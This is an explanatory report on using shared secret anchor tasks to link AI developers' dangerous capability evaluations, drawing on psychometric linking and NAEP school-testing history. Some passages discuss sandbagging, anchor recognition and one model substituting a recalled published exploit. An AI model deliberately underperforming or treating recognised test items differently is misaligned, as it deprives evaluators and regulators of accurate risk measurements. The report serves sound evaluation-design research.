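# Shared secret anchor tasks in developers' dangerous capability evaluations

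## What anchor tasks are and how they link two different test suites

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would enable severe harm, for example in biology or cyberattacks. Companies that build the most capable models run these evaluations before release and use the results to help decide which safeguards a model needs. Each company creates its own suite of tasks, so a score of 50% at one company can reflect quite different abilities from the same score at another, and a reader cannot tell from the scores alone which model is more dangerous.

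An anchor task appears unchanged in two or more otherwise different test suites. Because models given different suites all attempt it, analysts can use their results on it to put the results on all the other tasks on one scale, which is called linking. A fixed set of anchor tasks given together is an anchor block, and the developer's own set of tasks that the block is added to is the host suite. The method comes from school testing, where agencies give different pupils different question papers and still want comparable scores. The National Research Council's *Glossary* (1999), part of a study of common questions in otherwise different tests, defines embedding as including all or part of one test in another. The embedded questions may stay together or be spread through the host test.

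Developers have practical reasons to want comparable results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the safety policies that twelve AI companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. A company can hardly apply such a rule without comparing its model with a rival's. The policies also carry some legal weight, because California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework.

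### How developers' suites differ

Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards, which describe how a developer tested a new model, within two days of each other in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic and OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about their models' abilities in biology. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon (its "CB-1" level), but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one ("CB-2"). OpenAI rated Astra "High", meaning it could usefully help novices with known threats, but below "Critical", which covers helping experts develop novel ones. The two ratings look similar, but the companies used different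 tasks to test for them, so it remains unclear which model is more capable in biology.

Anthropic lists human-run and automated evaluations for each level, including a test of RNA sequence modelling and design. OpenAI lists four evaluations for High and four for Critical, three of which use unpublished laboratory data from outside scientists. Both companies list a test called AAV capsid packaging prediction, which concerns the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy. In cybersecurity, both report tests named ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic also reports OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, and OpenAI also reports SEC-Bench Pro, SRE-Bench and two internal sets.

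The suites also change from release to release. Anthropic announced a successor model on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) identifies several biology evaluations that Turner had not seen before. For one of them, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unshared experimental results from seven academics, so a rival could not rerun the test without the same private data.

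Scoring varies even within one company's suite. These are the four evaluations that OpenAI used for its High level, with Astra's results:

| Evaluation | Questions | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
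| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

On the virology questions, the model sees four to ten statements and earns credit only by selecting all the true ones and no false ones. The tacit knowledge questions offer four answers each, so blind guessing would earn about 25%. Three of the four thresholds come from the 80th percentile of human experts. The fourth, 80%, is the score the experts' most common answers would earn. Because the scoring and thresholds differ, comparing percentages between rows is of little use.

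The last column counts each refusal as a success because Astra declines some questions it might be able to answer, and OpenAI wants a cautious upper bound. On the tacit knowledge set, this changes the result for 16 of the 60 questions and raises Astra's score from well below the threshold to above it.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, instead excludes refused questions from the score. It wrote the virology questions and reported 57.8% in its own run on a pre-release version of Astra. If every refusal in OpenAI's run scored zero, excluding refusals would raise OpenAI's result to about 60.2%, so the refusal rule does not explain the whole difference. The model version, the prompts or chance could explain the rest.

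Developers also differ in elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget they use to bring out a model's best performance. On ExploitBench, which consists of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each flaw and pools the results. For the Critical biology tests, it also reports results for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse. Depending on the context, Anthropic uses either Mythos 5.1, to show underlying capability, or Fable 5.1, to show what the public gets. It generally takes figures for other companies' models from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself. A single row in such a comparison can therefore mix results from several testing set-ups.

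### The common-item design

School testers face a version of the same problem when two groups of unequal ability take two tests of unequal difficulty. If Group 1 averages 42% on its test and Group 2 averages 57% on its own, the second group may be more able or its test may be easier. The common-item design separates these explanations by including the same block of questions in both tests. Any difference in scores on that block reflects a difference in ability between the groups. If the scores on the remaining questions differ by more or less than ability explains, the rest is due to the difficulty of the tests.

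*IRT Equating using mirt*, a teaching text by Briggs, simulates such a case. Two groups of 500 imaginary students each take a 20-question test, and ten of the questions appear on both tests. On those ten, the first group averages 47.8% and the second 57.8%, because Briggs made the second group more able. When Briggs analyses each test separately, the software sets each group's average ability to zero, so the second group's advantage disappears from the results and can be recovered only by using the common questions.

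Turning percentages into a scale takes a formula for the chance of success. The simplest in wide use is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

logit P = ability − difficulty

Here P is the probability that a given examinee solves a given task. The logit of P is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(P / (1 − P)), and both ability and difficulty are measured in logits. An examinee whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, which is a logit of 0. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one logit above difficulty, and to 88% if it is two logits above. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves P unchanged. Two tests with no task or examinee in common therefore have scales with unrelated zero points.

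The two-parameter model, which Briggs uses, adds discrimination, a measure of how sharply a task separates abler examinees from less able ones:

logit P = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

The Rasch model is the case in which every task discriminates equally.

### A worked example

Suppose that two developers add the same anchor tasks to their own suites, and that the tasks within each set are equally hard. Model A solves 60% of the anchors and Model B solves 40%, but each model solves 50% of its own developer's suite.

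A's 60% success rate on the anchors has a logit of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405, and B's 40% has a logit of −0.405. The anchors are equally difficult for both models, so their difficulty cancels when we subtract B's logit from A's, and A is 0.81 logits more able than B. Both models scored 50% on their own suites, so without the anchors they would have looked equally able. A 50% success rate means that a suite's difficulty equals the model's ability, so A's suite must be 0.81 logits harder than B's.

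The link can also be used to predict the results of tests that nobody has run. A should succeed about 69% of the time on B's suite, and B about 31% of the time on A's. The two developers could check those figures if they later exchanged a few tasks.

The anchors alone are nearly enough to rank the two models and show that A is more capable. The host suites still matter because developers set their thresholds on their own suites. If each company in the example had set its threshold at 50%, both models would be exactly at the threshold, but the threshold for A would be 0.81 logits higher than the one for B. Anchors reveal this difference. A single large test for every developer would also reveal it, but would leave out the private data and specific threat scenarios for which companies build their own suites, and one leak could spoil the whole test.

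Assuming that all anchors are equally difficult can substantially understate the gap between the models. Suppose that half the anchors were two logits easier than average and half were two logits harder. The same results, 60% and 40%, would then imply a gap of about 1.8 logits, more than twice the gap under equal difficulty, because most of the tasks would be too easy or too hard to separate the models. Analysts therefore work from results on each task rather than the block's total. Discrimination also affects the estimated gap. If the anchors discriminated twice as sharply as the tasks in the suites, a gap of 0.81 in log odds on the anchors would correspond to only 0.41 on the suites' scale.

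### What the link assumes

Anchor tasks must measure the same abilities as the suites they link, because two models can rank differently on two tests in the same field. According to OpenAI, Astra got the highest score SecureBio has recorded to date on its Virology Capabilities Test, but on another of SecureBio's biology benchmarks Astra scored 61.6% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%. Which model did better on a set of anchor tasks would therefore depend on which of these tests the tasks resembled. A set of laboratory troubleshooting questions could link two suites of such questions reasonably well, but it would be a poor guide to the difficulty of a suite about protein design.

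Anchors must also work the same way in both suites. A context effect is a change in results on an unchanged task caused by the surrounding tasks, instructions, tools, time limits or stakes. Elicitation is an obvious source of such effects. A model that solves an anchor in 40% of single attempts will solve it 64% of the time if it gets two independent attempts and only the better one counts. That alone would produce a bigger advantage than A's in the example. If each developer runs the anchors under its own set-up, the scale compares models as their developers ran them, which may or may not be the comparison a regulator wants.

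Refusals can cause the same problem. On OpenAI's tacit knowledge questions, the score is either 63.33% or 90.00%, depending only on how one counts the questions the model refused to answer. That difference is 1.65 logits, twice the gap between A and B. Safeguards can also change between versions of a single model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with one layer of safeguards switched off, that rarely refused the requests in a misuse benchmark. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Developers would have to agree on which variant to test on the anchor tasks and how to score refusals.

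A model might also underperform on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed its models to do so on WMDP, a multiple-choice set about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, a drop of 0.92 logits. The harm to a link would depend on which tasks were affected. If A underperformed by the same number of logits on the anchors and on its own suite, its estimated ability would be too low, but the estimated difficulty of its suite would be correct because the two errors would cancel. If A underperformed only on the anchors, analysts would underestimate both its ability and the difficulty of its suite.

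The remaining assumption is that neither model has been exposed to the anchors before. Leakage means that anchor tasks or their answers reach a model's training data or the people who train it. Suppose A is no more capable than B and would solve 40% of unfamiliar anchors, but has memorised a third of the block. It solves that third and 40% of the rest, for a total of 60%. Every figure is the same as in the example without leakage, so the calculation again puts A's capability and its suite's difficulty 0.81 logits above B's, but this time both results are wrong.

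Familiarity is especially likely to inflate scores on published tasks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI suspects that familiarity with old software flaws inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded by exploiting that one. Even without inflation, a perfect score can't be used to link two suites, because the logit of 100% is infinite. The score shows that the model is above the tasks' level but not how far above.

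Even where these assumptions hold, anchors could not make scores on two suites interchangeable, as a school examiner would normally want. The National Research Council reserves "equating" for alternate forms of one test that share explicit content and statistical specifications and are administered under identical procedures. Developers' suites meet neither condition. Anchors could still support an estimate, with a margin of error, of how far apart two models or two thresholds lie.

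### Three ways to calibrate

Tasks differ in difficulty, so analysts have to estimate each one's place on the scale, a process called calibration. Briggs describes three ways to do this when two tests share questions.

In separate calibration, analysts fit the model to each test on its own, then look for the conversion that makes the two sets of estimates for the common questions agree. Under the Rasch model, the conversion is a single shift, like the 0.81 above. Under the two-parameter model, analysts may also have to stretch or shrink one scale. In the simulation, the true shift was 0.5, and three standard ways of computing it from the same ten questions gave 0.58, 0.45 and 0.49. A method that a few extreme questions could dominate gave the worst estimates of the stretch.

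Fixed calibration, which Briggs calls anchored calibration, keeps the common questions at their values from the first test while estimating everything else in the second. It estimated the second group's advantage at 0.498, which is almost exactly right, but it too underestimated the spread of ability within the group. Joint calibration estimates both tests at once and treats the questions a group never saw as missing data.

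For competing developers, the choice depends partly on which results each must share and with whom. With separate calibration, a company could keep the results on its own tasks private and exchange only its estimates for the anchors. This method also exposes an unreliable anchor, because its two difficulty estimates will differ by more than those of the other anchors. Fixed calibration applies the first company's anchor values to the second, so an unreliable anchor is easier to miss. Joint calibration uses all the data, but somebody must hold every company's task-by-task results.

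### Few models, many tasks

These methods were developed in settings with many examinees. A large school assessment may test thousands of pupils but give each only a few questions. In this arrangement, which the National Research Council calls matrix sampling, the agency divides a large pool of questions into short sets and gives each set to a random group of pupils. Each question's estimated difficulty is then based on answers from many pupils. Even so, Briggs warns that links based on ten common questions and 500 students per group can be rather noisy.

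In AI testing, by contrast, a developer may have only a handful of models worth testing but hundreds of tasks, and it can run the same model on the same task repeatedly. Schools can't do this because pupils remember questions they have seen, but a model can start each run with no memory of earlier ones. OpenAI ran its sandbagging test on 400 questions, with three samples of each.

Running a model on a task many times shows how often that model solves it, but not whether the task would be equally hard for a different model. Under the Rasch model, if model A is ahead of model B by 0.81 logits, B should solve an anchor in 80% of runs if A solves it in 90%, and in 10% if A solves it in 20%. Real models will depart from this pattern because of task-by-model interactions, in which a model does better or worse on a task than its general level and the task's general difficulty predict. A thousand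 more runs would only measure the departure more exactly. More anchors help because the departures can average out across tasks. More models help as well, and developers could also link suites through models that take several tests.

### Four design questions

As of December 2026, it is unclear whether any group of developers runs a shared secret anchor block. The September cards show some overlap between the two companies' suites, but a common benchmark is not an anchor block when each company runs it in its own way and its tasks may have been in a model's training data. Anyone building such a block would have to settle four matters.

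One question is how many common tasks the link needs. Suppose the block in the example held 20 tasks, of which A solved twelve and B eight. If the designers had picked two of the tasks differently, so that A solved ten and B still solved eight, the gap would have halved to 0.41 logits. The uncertainty that comes from the choice of anchors is called linking error. A longer block reduces it, but takes more work to write and exposes more secret material each time a developer runs it.

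Designers must also decide where in the host suite to put the anchors and how much of their surroundings to standardise. Pupils often do worse on tasks that come late in a test, because they tire and run out of time. This is a position effect, a context effect caused by a task's place in the test. An AI model that starts every task afresh has no such reason to do worse on later tasks, but one that works through a long session with a fixed budget might. Using the same tools, number of attempts and time limits for the anchors in each suite would make them behave more alike across suites. It would also make them look different from the tasks around them, and a model or developer that can recognise the anchors can treat them differently.

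Leakage grows more likely with every use, since each run puts the tasks on another company's computers and in front of more staff. Unlike school pupils, who gain by scoring high, developers may face costly safeguards or a delayed release if their model scores high on a dangerous capability evaluation. Designers therefore have to guard against accidental exposure, which raises scores, and against deliberate underperformance on recognised anchors.

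The last problem is how to share hazardous tasks. A school board that loses control of a mathematics question loses only that question, but a task that tests for help with a biological weapon may carry an information hazard, meaning that true information in the task, its answer or the results could cause harm if it spread. The most informative anchors may be those a company is least willing, or least legally able, to give a competitor, so the block would need a custodian, a body that holds the tasks and decides who may see or run them.

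## The same questions in a different test: the US reading results of 1986 and Georgia's state test of 1992

An anchor task links two tests correctly only if it is equally hard in both. Two cases from American school testing suggest that a question's difficulty can easily change when the test around it changes, even if the question itself stays the same.

Both cases involve the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey required by Congress that tracks what pupils across the country know. It reports results only for groups, not for individual pupils. In the 1980s the Educational Testing Service (ETS) ran it for the Education Department, testing about 100,000 pupils aged 9, 13 and 17.

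### The reading anomaly

ETS put some of the same questions in its 1984 and 1986 reading tests to track changes in pupils' reading. The 1986 results suggested that 9- and 17-year-olds had become substantially worse readers in two years, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly. Kiplinger and Linn (1993), in *Raising the Stakes of Test Administration*, put the fall among 17-year-olds at 0.12 standard deviations on the 23 repeated questions, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the 1984 ranking to about the 45th percentile.

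NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, found the drops unbelievable, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988), because the 13-year-olds' reading scores and the scores in other subjects looked normal, and neither state testing officials nor test publishers had seen a similar fall in reading. ETS looked for faults in its sampling and statistics, and considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a day of testing had upset the pupils, but found nothing that explained the drop. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control as the cause, but could not rule out the changes ETS had made to the test.

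ETS had changed several things, most of which seemed minor. The 1984 assessment covered reading and writing, while the 1986 one covered reading along with mathematics, science, computing, history and literature. The booklets, timing and administrative procedures also differed. Pupils took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and answered more background questions.

The Education Department appointed a panel of 15 experts, chaired by Edward Haertel of Stanford University, to investigate. *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that most of the panel blamed the changes in design and administration. The gap between low and high scorers was much wider in 1986 than in 1984, and the panel thought the earlier date and extra questions might have hurt weaker pupils most. It also suspected the 1984 results had been unusually high. Stricter graduation rules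 introduced in 1983 might have led more pupils to drop out for a time, which would have raised the average among the 17-year-olds who stayed.

One panel member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented. She argued that the decline was real and came from changes in curriculum and teaching. Schools had moved away from phonics, which teaches children to connect letters with sounds, and she thought this might have harmed weak readers among the 9-year-olds. Haertel replied that curricula do not change fast enough to explain such a large drop.

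The wider gap between pupils fits both explanations, since weak readers might suffer most from poorer teaching or from a less familiar test. But phonics is a poor explanation for the 17-year-olds' results, because they had learnt to read about ten years earlier.

### How the 1988 bridge study worked

Further analysis of the existing data could not settle the dispute, because the observed change combined two unknowns:

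observed change = real change in reading + effect of the new test version

In 1988 ETS tried to measure the effect of the new version by giving the 1984 test to one sample of pupils and the 1986 test to a comparable sample. Testers call this a bridge study. If the two samples read equally well on average, any gap between their results comes from the tests or from sampling error. Subtracting that gap from the observed change leaves the real change.

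If pupils who took the 1986 version in 1988 had scored 0.09 standard deviations lower than pupils who took the 1984 version that year, then 0.09 of the 0.12 drop would have come from the test and only 0.03 from a real decline in reading. ETS could also compare the pupils who took the 1984 version in 1988 with the pupils of 1984, without correcting for a change of test.

*‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) summarised the findings of *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). Average reading proficiency had declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages, then returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The large apparent drops probably arose because pupils in 1986 met the 1984 questions in a different context. Chall was therefore right that some decline was real, but a lasting change in teaching is unlikely to explain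 a decline that reversed within two years.

The original data showed a slight improvement for 13-year-olds, but the bridge study changed it to a slight decline. Both changes were small and may be partly noise. If they are real, the new version of the test made 13-year-olds look better and the other two age groups look worse, so no single correction would have suited all three.

NAEP still left the 1986 results out of its January 1990 report on reading trends because it did not fully understand them. A bridge between two whole versions of the test measures the combined effect of all their differences, so it cannot by itself identify which change mattered. The correction also assumes that the new version had the same effect on pupils in 1986 as in 1988.

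The bridge report ended with a rule: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that NAEP use new questions to measure long-term trends only after including them in two consecutive assessments.

### What NAEP did next

Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes how NAEP then separated its main assessment, which could change as curricula changed, from a long-term trend assessment, which kept the same booklets and procedures. When NAEP updated the trend assessment in 2004, it ran the old and new procedures side by side. Haertel's *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (2016) notes that the results differed by just a few points, so NAEP could continue the trend line.

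Questions can become easier or harder even when the test stays the same. Kolen's example is a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. It became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had become better at science.

*Measuring Change in a Changing World* (Ho, 2022) grades bridge studies as bronze, silver or gold. In a bronze study, testers include a fairly small number of old questions in the new test. In a silver study, they give the complete old and new tests at the later date. In a gold study, they give both tests at both dates, as NAEP did when it moved from paper to computers. The gold design can show whether the effect of the new version changes over time. The 1988 study had to assume that it did not.

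An anchor block shared between developers is a bronze bridge, a design Ho regards as standard when nobody expects a substantial change in what the test measures, who takes it or how they take it. If the old and new questions turn out not to be comparable, this design guarantees only a tentative measure of progress. Developers' suites already differ in content and method, and Ho recommends a stronger design under those conditions.

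### NAEP mathematics in Georgia's state test

Kiplinger and Linn were studying a different question, whether NAEP underestimates pupils' abilities because they have no reason to try. Some evidence suggested that it does. In a 1991 field test, 28% of eighth-graders said they had tried only "somewhat hard" or "not at all hard" on the mathematics questions.

Brown and Walberg had run an experiment in three Chicago schools, in which some teachers read out an extra appeal asking pupils to do their best for themselves, their parents and their teacher. Those teachers' classes scored 0.30 standard deviations higher in mathematics than classes that heard the usual instructions, enough to lift a typical pupil from the 50th to the 62nd percentile. In pilot studies for NAEP, neither money nor special instructions made a significant difference overall, although eighth-graders responded in schools where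 the researchers had not already run a session.

Georgia's state test let researchers study the stakes of a test in ordinary use. Pupils never received their own scores, but officials used the results to allocate money for remedial teaching and to evaluate schools' programmes. Kiplinger and Linn expected teachers to encourage their pupils more on this test than on NAEP, which at the time reported no results below state level.

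The researchers chose a block of eighth-grade mathematics questions that a sample of Georgia's pupils had taken in February 1990, during NAEP's first trial of state-level testing. NAEP had since released the block, which had 18 questions and a 15-minute limit. Georgia's answer forms could not accommodate the one open-ended question, so the researchers dropped it. To reduce the burden on each pupil, they split the other 17 into the first nine and the last eight, and allowed seven and a half minutes for each set.

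In May 1992, Georgia put the first nine questions in two of the state test's four forms and the last eight in the other two. The questions were always the final section of a test that took about four and a half hours, usually spread over two days. Usable data came from 80,836 pupils, split almost equally between the two sets.

On the first nine questions, the average rose from 4.84 correct answers in 1990 to 5.24 in 1992, a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. On the last eight, it fell from 2.43 to 2.36, a change of −0.04 standard deviations, which was well within sampling error. Boys, girls, white pupils and black pupils all showed the same pattern. An analyst who had only the first nine questions would have reported a clear improvement. Across all 17, the average rose from 7.27 to 7.60, which was also within the margin of error.

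### Question by question

The table gives the percentage of Georgia's pupils who answered each question correctly. The numbering leaves out the open-ended question, which came second to last.

| Question | Subject | 1990 (NAEP) | 1992 (state test) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measurement | 57.6 | 58.4 | +0.8 |
| 2 | Numbers | 46.4 | 51.7 | +5.3 |
| 3 | Geometry | 64.7 | 70.4 | +5.7 |
| 4 | Measurement | 90.2 | 86.9 | −3.3 |
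| 5 | Data and probability | 44.3 | 51.3 | +7.0 |
| 6 | Numbers | 36.7 | 43.7 | +7.0 |
| 7 | Algebra | 40.3 | 47.3 | +7.0 |
| 8 | Data and probability | 64.3 | 69.1 | +4.8 |
| 9 | Measurement | 39.3 | 45.1 | +5.8 |
| 10 | Geometry | 66.7 | 58.5 | −8.2 |
| 11 | Geometry | 28.4 | 28.7 | +0.3 |
| 12 | Numbers | 16.9 | 19.6 | +2.7 |
| 13 | Geometry | 20.5 | 26.1 | +5.6 |
| 14 | Geometry | 22.1 | 21.0 | −1.1 |
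| 15 | Algebra | 16.0 | 16.3 | +0.3 |
| 16 | Algebra | 33.2 | 31.2 | −2.0 |
| 17 | Data and probability | 39.2 | 34.4 | −4.8 |

The two columns of percentages have a correlation of 0.97, so questions that were hard in 1990 were generally still hard in 1992. Most of the individual changes are difficult to interpret because the 1990 sample was far smaller than the 1992 one, and its percentages have standard errors of up to 2.9 points. For a question of medium difficulty, a change of less than about six points could easily be chance.

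The largest change was on question 10, about what a triangle looks like after it is flipped over a line, where the share of correct answers fell by 8.2 points. The question was tenth in the NAEP block but first in the section in Georgia's test, and Kiplinger and Linn suggest that the new position may have caused the fall. This drop accounts for the whole decline on the last eight questions, since the average score on the other seven rose by about 0.01 of a correct answer.

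Kiplinger and Linn also consider whether higher stakes helped only on easier questions. Extra effort can help pupils with material they already know, but not with material beyond them. The first nine questions were much easier than the last eight, but difficulty alone does not explain why only the first nine improved, because questions of similar difficulty moved in opposite directions. Questions 9 and 17 had almost identical results in 1990, yet question 9 gained 5.8 points and question 17 lost 4.8. Questions 3 and 10 were also close in 1990, and they moved apart by almost 14 points.

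Splitting the block may itself have affected the results. In 1990, pupils had to divide 15 minutes between all the questions, so time spent on the early ones left less for the harder ones later. In 1992, pupils given the first nine questions could spend all seven and a half minutes on them. That could have raised scores even if pupils were no more able and tried no harder than in 1990.

### What differed between the forms

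Georgia's four forms allow a cleaner comparison. Schools handed them out in rotation, so the groups of pupils who took each form differed only by chance. Each set of NAEP questions appeared in two of the forms, with different material before it in each.

Pupils averaged 2.23 on the last eight questions when they took them straight after the state's own mathematics section, and 2.49 when they took them after science. This gap of 0.15 standard deviations is almost as large as the 0.18 gain on the first nine questions between 1990 and 1992. On those nine, the gap between forms was only 0.04. In both comparisons, the lower average came from the form in which pupils had done the state's mathematics section more recently. They may have been tired of mathematics, but the forms differed in other ways too, and two comparisons are too few to tell whether tiredness was the cause.

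Using only one form would have changed the study's result. If Georgia had put the last eight questions only in the form where they followed mathematics, the average would have fallen by 0.12 standard deviations since 1990, as much as in the reading anomaly. If it had put them only in the other form, the average would have risen by 0.03 standard deviations.

### Why Georgia could not separate the causes

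Stakes were only one of the differences between NAEP in 1990 and Georgia's test in 1992. The 1992 pupils belonged to a different year group and took the test in May instead of February, after two to three more months of teaching. The material around the questions and the time limits had also changed. The questions were public by then, so some pupils might have practised them. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gain on the first nine questions, and the study's single observed change isn't enough to separate their effects.

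Kiplinger and Linn conclude that NAEP scores would not be substantially higher if its stakes matched those of Georgia's test. Extra teaching and practice would tend to raise scores, so the small overall gain is stronger evidence against a large effect of stakes. But the shared questions came last in a long test, which could have lowered scores and hidden part of such an effect. The study also does not show what would happen if pupils themselves faced rewards or penalties.

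Georgia could have learned more by running a bridge study in May 1992, in which some pupils, chosen at random, took the original block under NAEP's conditions and the rest took it inside the state test. Both groups would have had the same amount of teaching, so a difference between their results would have come from the setting, including its stakes. To separate the stakes from the rest of the setting, Georgia would have needed a third group, which took the state test after being told that the results would not count.

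The form comparison worked like a small bridge study, because equivalent groups answered the same questions at the same time. But it measured only the difference between Georgia's own forms, and no group in 1992 connected those forms to NAEP's original conditions.

### The same order with a different average

In *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, Mazzeo and von Davier examine an international school survey that rotates blocks of questions through different positions. They say common questions can link one round of testing to the next only if the questions' average difficulty and order of difficulty stay the same.

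Georgia's correlation of 0.97 is evidence only about the questions' order of difficulty. If the percentage correct had fallen by exactly five points on every question, the correlation would have been 1. An analyst who assumed the questions were as hard as before would have concluded the pupils had become less able.

The average matters because the Rasch model links two scales by a single shift. In Georgia, the average shift calculated from the statewide percentages was 0.17 logits upwards on the first nine questions and 0.02 downwards on the last eight. An analyst using either set would count its average shift as a change in pupils' ability, whatever the cause.

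Comparing anchors with one another can find a question like number 10, whose difficulty changed more than its neighbours' did, but it would miss a context effect that all the anchors share. If a new setting makes every anchor harder by the same amount, none stands out, and the whole effect ends up in the estimate of ability. Mazzeo and von Davier therefore doubt that simply embedding old questions in a redesigned test would be adequate, and recommend a bridge study. They report that NAEP now repeats intact clusters of questions and assumes that any change might matter unless there is evidence otherwise.

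### A bridge for AI models

Developers could run a bridge study much more easily than ETS could. They can test the same model on the anchors in both settings because it can start each run afresh, whereas school testers need two comparable groups of pupils. A developer could run the block alone under an agreed set-up, then again inside the host suite. If a model solved 60% of the anchors alone and 50% inside the suite, and the anchors were equally difficult, the context effect would be about 0.41 logits, half the gap between Models A and B in the earlier worked example.

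A developer could also find the cause more easily than ETS, which changed many things between 1984 and 1986 and could not go back to test each one on the same pupils. The developer could change the tools, the time limit or the surrounding tasks one at a time and repeat the runs.

The developer would probably have to repeat this for each new model. Mazzeo and von Davier warn that context effects are hard to predict and may differ between groups of test-takers, and the effects may also differ between AI models. A longer time limit, for instance, might help a model that can use the extra time but not one that stops early.

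The comparison would be misleading if the model or its developer recognised the anchors when they appeared alone, because recognition would cause some of the apparent context effect. The extra runs would also increase the risk of leakage.

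## The 1999 National Research Council study of embedding national questions in state tests

Georgia once put national questions into its state test for research. In 1998 Congress asked whether every state could do so routinely, to give each pupil a national score alongside the state one. In the National Research Council's *Embedding Questions* (1999), an expert committee concluded that the designs closest to an anchor block could not do this.

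### What Congress asked

American states decide what their schools teach and which tests they use. In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics. Congress barred the use of federal funds to try out or give these tests in fiscal year 1998, allowing only very limited development work. It also ordered a study of whether scores from existing tests could be put on a common scale instead. When that study concluded that the tests were too different, Congress asked about a compromise in which states would embed questions from NAEP or another national test in their own tests.

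Embedding common questions would let states keep their tests and would add little testing time for pupils. But the committee wanted a national score to mean the same level of performance in every state, and to match what the pupil would have scored on the whole national test. Achieve, an independent policy organisation, had already tried to develop a way to embed common questions and had given up.

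AI developers use their own evaluation suites and thresholds, which are hard to compare, much as the states' thresholds were. The report's chapter *Common Measures for Purposes Other Than Individual Scores* quotes a 1996 paper by Musick, who asked why 84% of pupils met one state's standard in eighth-grade mathematics when only 13% met another's. Musick suggested that much of the difference might come from the standards.

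The committee examined three designs, which the National Academies' *Three Designs for Embedding* describes in detail.

### The whole national test, given separately

In the double-duty design, pupils take the complete national test under its publisher's standard conditions. They take the state's questions separately, at about the same time, under whatever conditions the state prefers. The national score is based on the whole national test. The state score combines the state's questions with the national questions that match its curriculum, so those national questions count toward both scores.

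Pupils don't have to answer similar questions on two tests, and the state has to write questions only for material the national test leaves out. The state questions come separately and are unlikely to affect the national score, so that score is about as good as it would be without them. More than 20 states were already using this approach.

For a common measure, though, all the states would have to choose the same national test, and no test was used that way. NAEP could not be that test because each pupil takes only a small part of it. Embedding also saves little time where the national test overlaps little with the state's curriculum. If national questions count towards a state score that teachers are under pressure to raise, teachers may coach pupils on those questions, which would inflate the national score too.

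### Intact NAEP blocks in the state test

The NAEP-blocks design saves time by using only part of the national test. Every pupil takes the same three blocks, which add 45 to 75 minutes per subject. The state can put them in its own test, preferably at the start, or give them separately soon before or after it. Either way, the state copies NAEP's conditions as closely as possible, including the time limits, testing dates, calculator use and rules on which pupils to include. It cannot add or drop individual questions.

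Each pupil gets the usual state score and an estimated NAEP performance level, with a margin of error. Analysts estimate the level from the pupil's answers to the NAEP questions and NAEP's existing data on each question. In theory they could also use answers to the state's questions, but the committee thought this generally impractical.

Because every state uses the same questions under similar conditions, the results are easier to compare than if each state had picked its own. But three blocks are a small sample of NAEP, and probably an unbalanced one, because each block isn't designed to represent the whole assessment. States would probably have to use blocks that NAEP had already published, which could make the sample even less representative. Wide use of secret blocks would put NAEP's own results at risk, since teachers might prepare pupils for those questions. NAEP also estimates results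 for groups by combining pupils' answers with information about their backgrounds, so analysts would need another method to score individuals.

The committee cited a 1998 study by McLaughlin to show how imprecise an individual score could be. In that study, the 95% confidence interval for one pupil's score in eighth-grade mathematics was 70 points wide. With that much uncertainty, about 70% of pupils would be placed in the right performance level, 14% in a level too low and 16% in one too high. The thresholds have been 262 for Basic, 299 for Proficient and 333 for Advanced since the early 1990s (Yee and Cramer, 2026, *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*). A pupil with an estimated score of 298 could therefore be anywhere from the bottom of Basic to the bottom of Advanced.

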